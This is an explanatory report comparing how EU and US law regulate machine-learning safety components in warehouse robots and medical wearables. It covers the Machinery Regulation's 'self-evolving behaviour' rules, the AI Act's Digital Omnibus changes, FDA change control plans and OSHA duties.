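GXO and Apptronik can set the safety targets for their own trials, but anyone who sells a robot must also comply with the law. In Europe, makers must assess a machine's safety before selling it, and an outside examiner must take part for some products. The United States reviews many medical devices before sale but leaves the safety of workplace robots mostly to employers.

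### Which learned components need an outside examiner

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers warehouse vehicles, robot arms and humanoids, but not aircraft or machines built for temporary laboratory research. For most machinery, the maker alone assesses compliance and then attaches the CE mark, which declares that the product meets EU requirements, although *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on robots, describes outside evaluators as testing whether machines comply.

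An annex lists the exceptions in two parts. Products in Part A always need a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. It may examine the design, audit the maker's quality system or check each machine. Products in Part B need a notified body unless the maker follows harmonised standards (standards the EU has officially recognised) that cover every relevant requirement for that kind of product.

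Part A has two entries on machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components that ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The other covers machines with such a system built in, and for these machines the notified body assesses only that system. Neither entry covers a network that only plans a vehicle's route. Part B lists devices that detect people, whether they use a laser or a neural network.

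### Does a locked model evolve?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, it means behaviour that keeps changing after sale, which excludes a locked model. One requirement supports this reading, because under it makers must consider hazards that may arise later from the "intended evolution" of such behaviour. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose but are not themselves rules, also support it. The recitals in the signed text, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions.

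But a locked neural network fits that exemption badly, because its behaviour came from data and not from a programmer. The recitals also justify outside assessment on the grounds that such systems are dependent on data, opaque, autonomous and connected. A locked network is at least dependent on data and opaque.

Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* therefore argues that a model with fixed parameters may still count as self-evolving if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells certification, so it would benefit from this broad reading. But a narrow reading, limited to systems that keep learning after deployment, would leave very little in Part A, because only a small share of deployed systems do so (Intertek, 2025) and the Regulation bars a machine from changing its own settings where this could create a hazard.

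The narrow reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving", although the broad one better fits the stated reasons for the rule. The European Commission is preparing a guide, but its editors had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions by October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Commission's guide will not be binding, so a court may eventually have to decide which reading applies.

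For a person detector, the answer matters most if the vehicle's maker builds it in:

| Person detector | Adaptive model | Locked model, on the narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover everything |
| Built in by the vehicle's maker | Notified body, for the detector only | Apparently the maker alone |

The last cell follows from a difference between the two lists. Part A has a separate entry for built-in systems, but the entry for person detectors in Part B appears to cover only devices sold separately. A company that trains and locks its own detector might therefore avoid the outside assessment that the same detector would need if a supplier sold it.

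For now, the narrow reading gives a supplier little advantage. Draft minutes from the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record concerns that existing standards only partly cover the new requirements, especially on AI. As long as coverage is partial, a notified body must assess a separately sold detector even if it is locked.

### Records that only the authorities can demand

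Every machine must be able to keep a log of the safety software versions installed after sale, for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space, be correctable at all times, and record data on their safety-related decisions. The maker must ensure that these data remain available for a year.

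These records exist only to prove compliance to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, and the Regulation gives an injured worker no right to see them. An authority can also ask for source code or programming logic, but the Regulation defines source code as something humans can understand, and a network's weights hardly fit that definition. To investigate why a system failed to detect a person, the authority would need the model itself and images to test it on.

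### How machinery left the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties for high-risk AI systems. As adopted, it classed an AI system as high-risk if the system was a product that needed outside assessment under certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one. The Act's first annex lists these laws in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A. Almost none of the Act applies to products covered by Section B, such as aircraft, and lawmakers instead carry its requirements into the product laws.

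The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B and requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must do this through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given by a law. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

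The adopted text requires these acts to apply by 2 August 2028. Once the Commission adopts them, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have two months to object, and either side can extend this by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt them by about the start of April 2028. The amendments to machinery law contain no fallback if the acts are late.

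The duties had not yet begun to apply to machinery and, under the original Act, would have started in August 2027. The Omnibus also postponed them to 2 August 2028 for the products that stayed in Section A. If the Commission meets its deadline, AI requirements will apply to machinery no later than to those products.

### What the removed duties would have required

The AI Act's logging duty would have required a forklift's person detector to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people could trace dangerous situations. The maker and the employer would each have had to keep any logs they controlled for at least six months.

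The transparency duty would have required the instructions to give the employer the detector's accuracy, its known limitations and the circumstances in which it could endanger someone. If the detector often missed people crouching behind boxes, the instructions would have had to include that.

To allow human oversight, the maker would have had to design the system so that a person could understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An emergency brake acts too fast for a driver to approve each decision, so oversight here would mostly mean a clear signal when the detector isn't working and a manual brake that always works.

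The delegated acts must reflect these duties for makers, but the Omnibus list leaves out the AI Act's article on organisations that use high-risk systems. That article would have required employers to assign competent people to oversee the system and to inform workers and their representatives before using it. Employers still have duties under general workplace-safety law, but the Omnibus doesn't require the Commission to replace the AI-specific ones.

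### Double regulation or a gap?

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, present the European Trade Union Confederation's case against the change. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They object that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer the safeguards, and that technical standards cannot create a protection missing from the law.

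The Machinery Regulation requires some machines to record their safety decisions, so the claim that it contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations goes too far. But if locked models don't count as self-evolving, the requirement will not cover most learned detectors, and the driver in the example would be right to worry. Even if it did apply, neither the driver nor a safety representative would have a right to the recorded data.

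Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The Omnibus definition doesn't exclude such braking. It includes components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people, as well as any whose failure endangers them.

The argument for the change, as the law firm Freshfields summarises it, was that adding a second set of rules to existing safety law would duplicate work and hinder innovation. The rules would have overlapped for the maker of a self-evolving detector, who would have had to keep one set of records for a year under machinery law and another for at least six months under the AI Act. The maker might also have needed an examiner designated under both laws.

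However, the AI Act already let makers combine much of this paperwork, and the Omnibus contains a more cautious remedy. For products still in Section A, the Commission can limit a duty under the AI Act where the product law already gives equal or better protection, so the duty stays until an equivalent exists. For machinery, lawmakers removed the duties first and ordered the replacement afterwards. The unions therefore have the better argument about the method, whatever the final requirements look like.

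### Medical devices stay under the AI Act

Medical devices remain in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I. Insulin pumps, surgical navigation systems and watches that warn of heart trouble must therefore meet the Act's high-risk duties directly if they use AI in the way the Act describes and European device law requires a notified body to assess them. Device law requires that assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

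The duties apply from 2 August 2028. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which duties it will limit because device law already covers them. In December 2025 it proposed, in a separate revision of device law, moving medical devices to Section B, but the Omnibus did not make that change.

If a maker lawfully sells at least one unit of a product before the deadline, it can keep selling that product without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives makers a reason to leave the learned model in an older product unchanged, even where retraining would make it more accurate.

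### How the FDA clears a learned device

The FDA reviews devices that use AI through the same routes as other medical devices. Most AI devices go through 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. If nothing comparable exists and the risk is low to moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route, which creates a new device category. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires much more evidence.

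Apple's irregular-pulse notification went through the FDA's De Novo pathway in 2018, and Fitbit's received 510(k) clearance in 2022. The 510(k) pathway, which compares a new device with one already legally marketed, is faster but doesn't require every device to reach the same accuracy level.

Updates are a problem for this system because a learned model is easy to retrain. Normally, a maker needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the FDA can also approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again. According to the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts:

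- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on data from a new sensor
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another

The FDA reviews the method in advance but usually doesn't see the results before an update goes out, so the pass marks matter a lot. If a plan allowed each version to be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent without breaking the rule. Apple's plan for its blood-pressure feature prevents this by comparing every version with the original.

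The test also has to be large enough. The margin of error for a sensitivity p measured on n real cases is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a sensitivity of 90 percent and 300 cases, the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, which is too wide to reliably detect a loss of 2 points. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 865 cases.

### Where wellness ends

The FDA does not review low-risk products intended only for general wellness, such as step counters and sleep trackers. This exemption is hard to apply to wearables because the same optical sensor can be used for a fitness display or a medical warning. In July 2025 the agency told the wearables company Whoop that its blood-pressure feature was an unapproved medical device, arguing that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing hypertension.

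Revised guidance from January 2026 is more permissive. A non-invasive wearable can now estimate blood pressure and still count as a wellness product if the maker presents the value only for purposes such as fitness or recovery. The product must not claim to diagnose or treat a disease, replace an authorised medical device or guide treatment. It may suggest that the wearer see a professional about an unusual value, but it must not name a disease or call the value medically abnormal.

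Under these criteria, a watch that shows how blood pressure varies with sleep can be a wellness product, while one that warns of possible hypertension or atrial fibrillation is a medical device. The classification depends more on what the maker claims than on how difficult the measurement is, so a wearer may see a plausible blood-pressure number from a network whose accuracy no regulator has checked. A normal-looking number could reassure someone with an undiagnosed condition just as much as the absence of a medical alert.

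### What American law asks of workplace robots

US employers don't need federal approval before using a warehouse robot. OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, has no standard specifically for robots, but its general rules on guarding machines, cutting off their energy during maintenance and operating industrial trucks apply where relevant.

The "general duty clause" also requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA can use voluntary industry standards as evidence that a hazard is recognised and that a practical remedy exists. The clause works well for a robot arm without a fence, but less well for a detector that misses people in unusual poses, because the employer may have no way of knowing about the weakness and the clause does not require the maker to disclose it.

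### A vehicle with a learned person detector

Suppose a company sells a warehouse vehicle with a locked camera-based detector, bought from a supplier, that can stop the wheels:

| | European Union, from January 2027 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The vehicle's maker assesses the vehicle; a notified body assesses the detector | No agency has to approve it; buyers may ask for private certification |
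| In the warehouse | The employer checks that the vehicle suits the site | The employer looks for recognised hazards |
| After an accident | Authorities can demand records and order a recall | The employer reports serious injuries; OSHA may inspect |

The notified body examines the detector once, and the vehicle doesn't need a second outside assessment just because it contains that detector. A certificate issued for the detector under the old directive stays valid until it expires. According to the European Commission, however, the product must meet any new AI requirements, and a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate for those alone.

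A year later, the supplier retrains the network to handle a new type of safety vest. Under the Machinery Regulation, the update is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes further protection necessary, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety controls. A planned update therefore doesn't count, even if the new version misses more crouching people. The supplier still has to tell the notified body about changes that could affect the certified design, and it must correct or recall a detector that no longer complies.

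A warehouse that retrains the network on its own footage takes a greater legal risk. In Europe, if the retraining counts as a substantial modification, the warehouse takes on the manufacturer's obligations and has to assess the changed product. In the United States, it would not need permission to retrain the network, but as the employer it would still be responsible for the hazard. It would have to report a worker's death to OSHA within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24.

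### A watch whose rhythm model changes

Now suppose a watch warns of possible atrial fibrillation, and its maker retrains the model to produce fewer false alerts:

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | A notified body assesses the software as a medical device, and from August 2028 new products must also meet the AI Act | The FDA reviews the evidence and any change plan |
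| Update within an approved plan | The notified body may still have to approve it under device law | The maker tests and releases it without a new application |
| Other significant update | The notified body assesses it | The maker applies to the FDA again |
| After release | The maker monitors the device and reports serious incidents | The maker reports deaths and serious injuries; the FDA can inspect its records |

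An American plan might allow the maker to retrain the model on new recordings, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original model's. Such a plan would not cover detecting a second heart condition, so the maker would need to submit a new application.

Under a similar provision in the AI Act, a maker does not need a new assessment for changes it set out in the initial one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that this is harder to apply to a model that keeps learning after sale. The maker may know the limits within which the model will change but not how it will change within them. The Commission has not yet clarified whether such a change counts as foreseen, a question that does not arise for a locked model.

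If the maker first sold the watch before August 2028, retraining the model to reduce false alarms could also end the watch's exemption from the AI Act. That depends on whether the new model counts as a significant change in design. If it does, the maker would have to meet all the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

Incident reports are a poor check on such an update. The reports about the TruDi navigation system were not enough to establish what caused the injuries. A watch's missed alerts are even harder to trace, because a wearer who gets no alert from the retrained model during an episode usually has no reason to report anything. As with the Apple Heart Study, counting the missed cases would take ECG recordings from people who received no alert.
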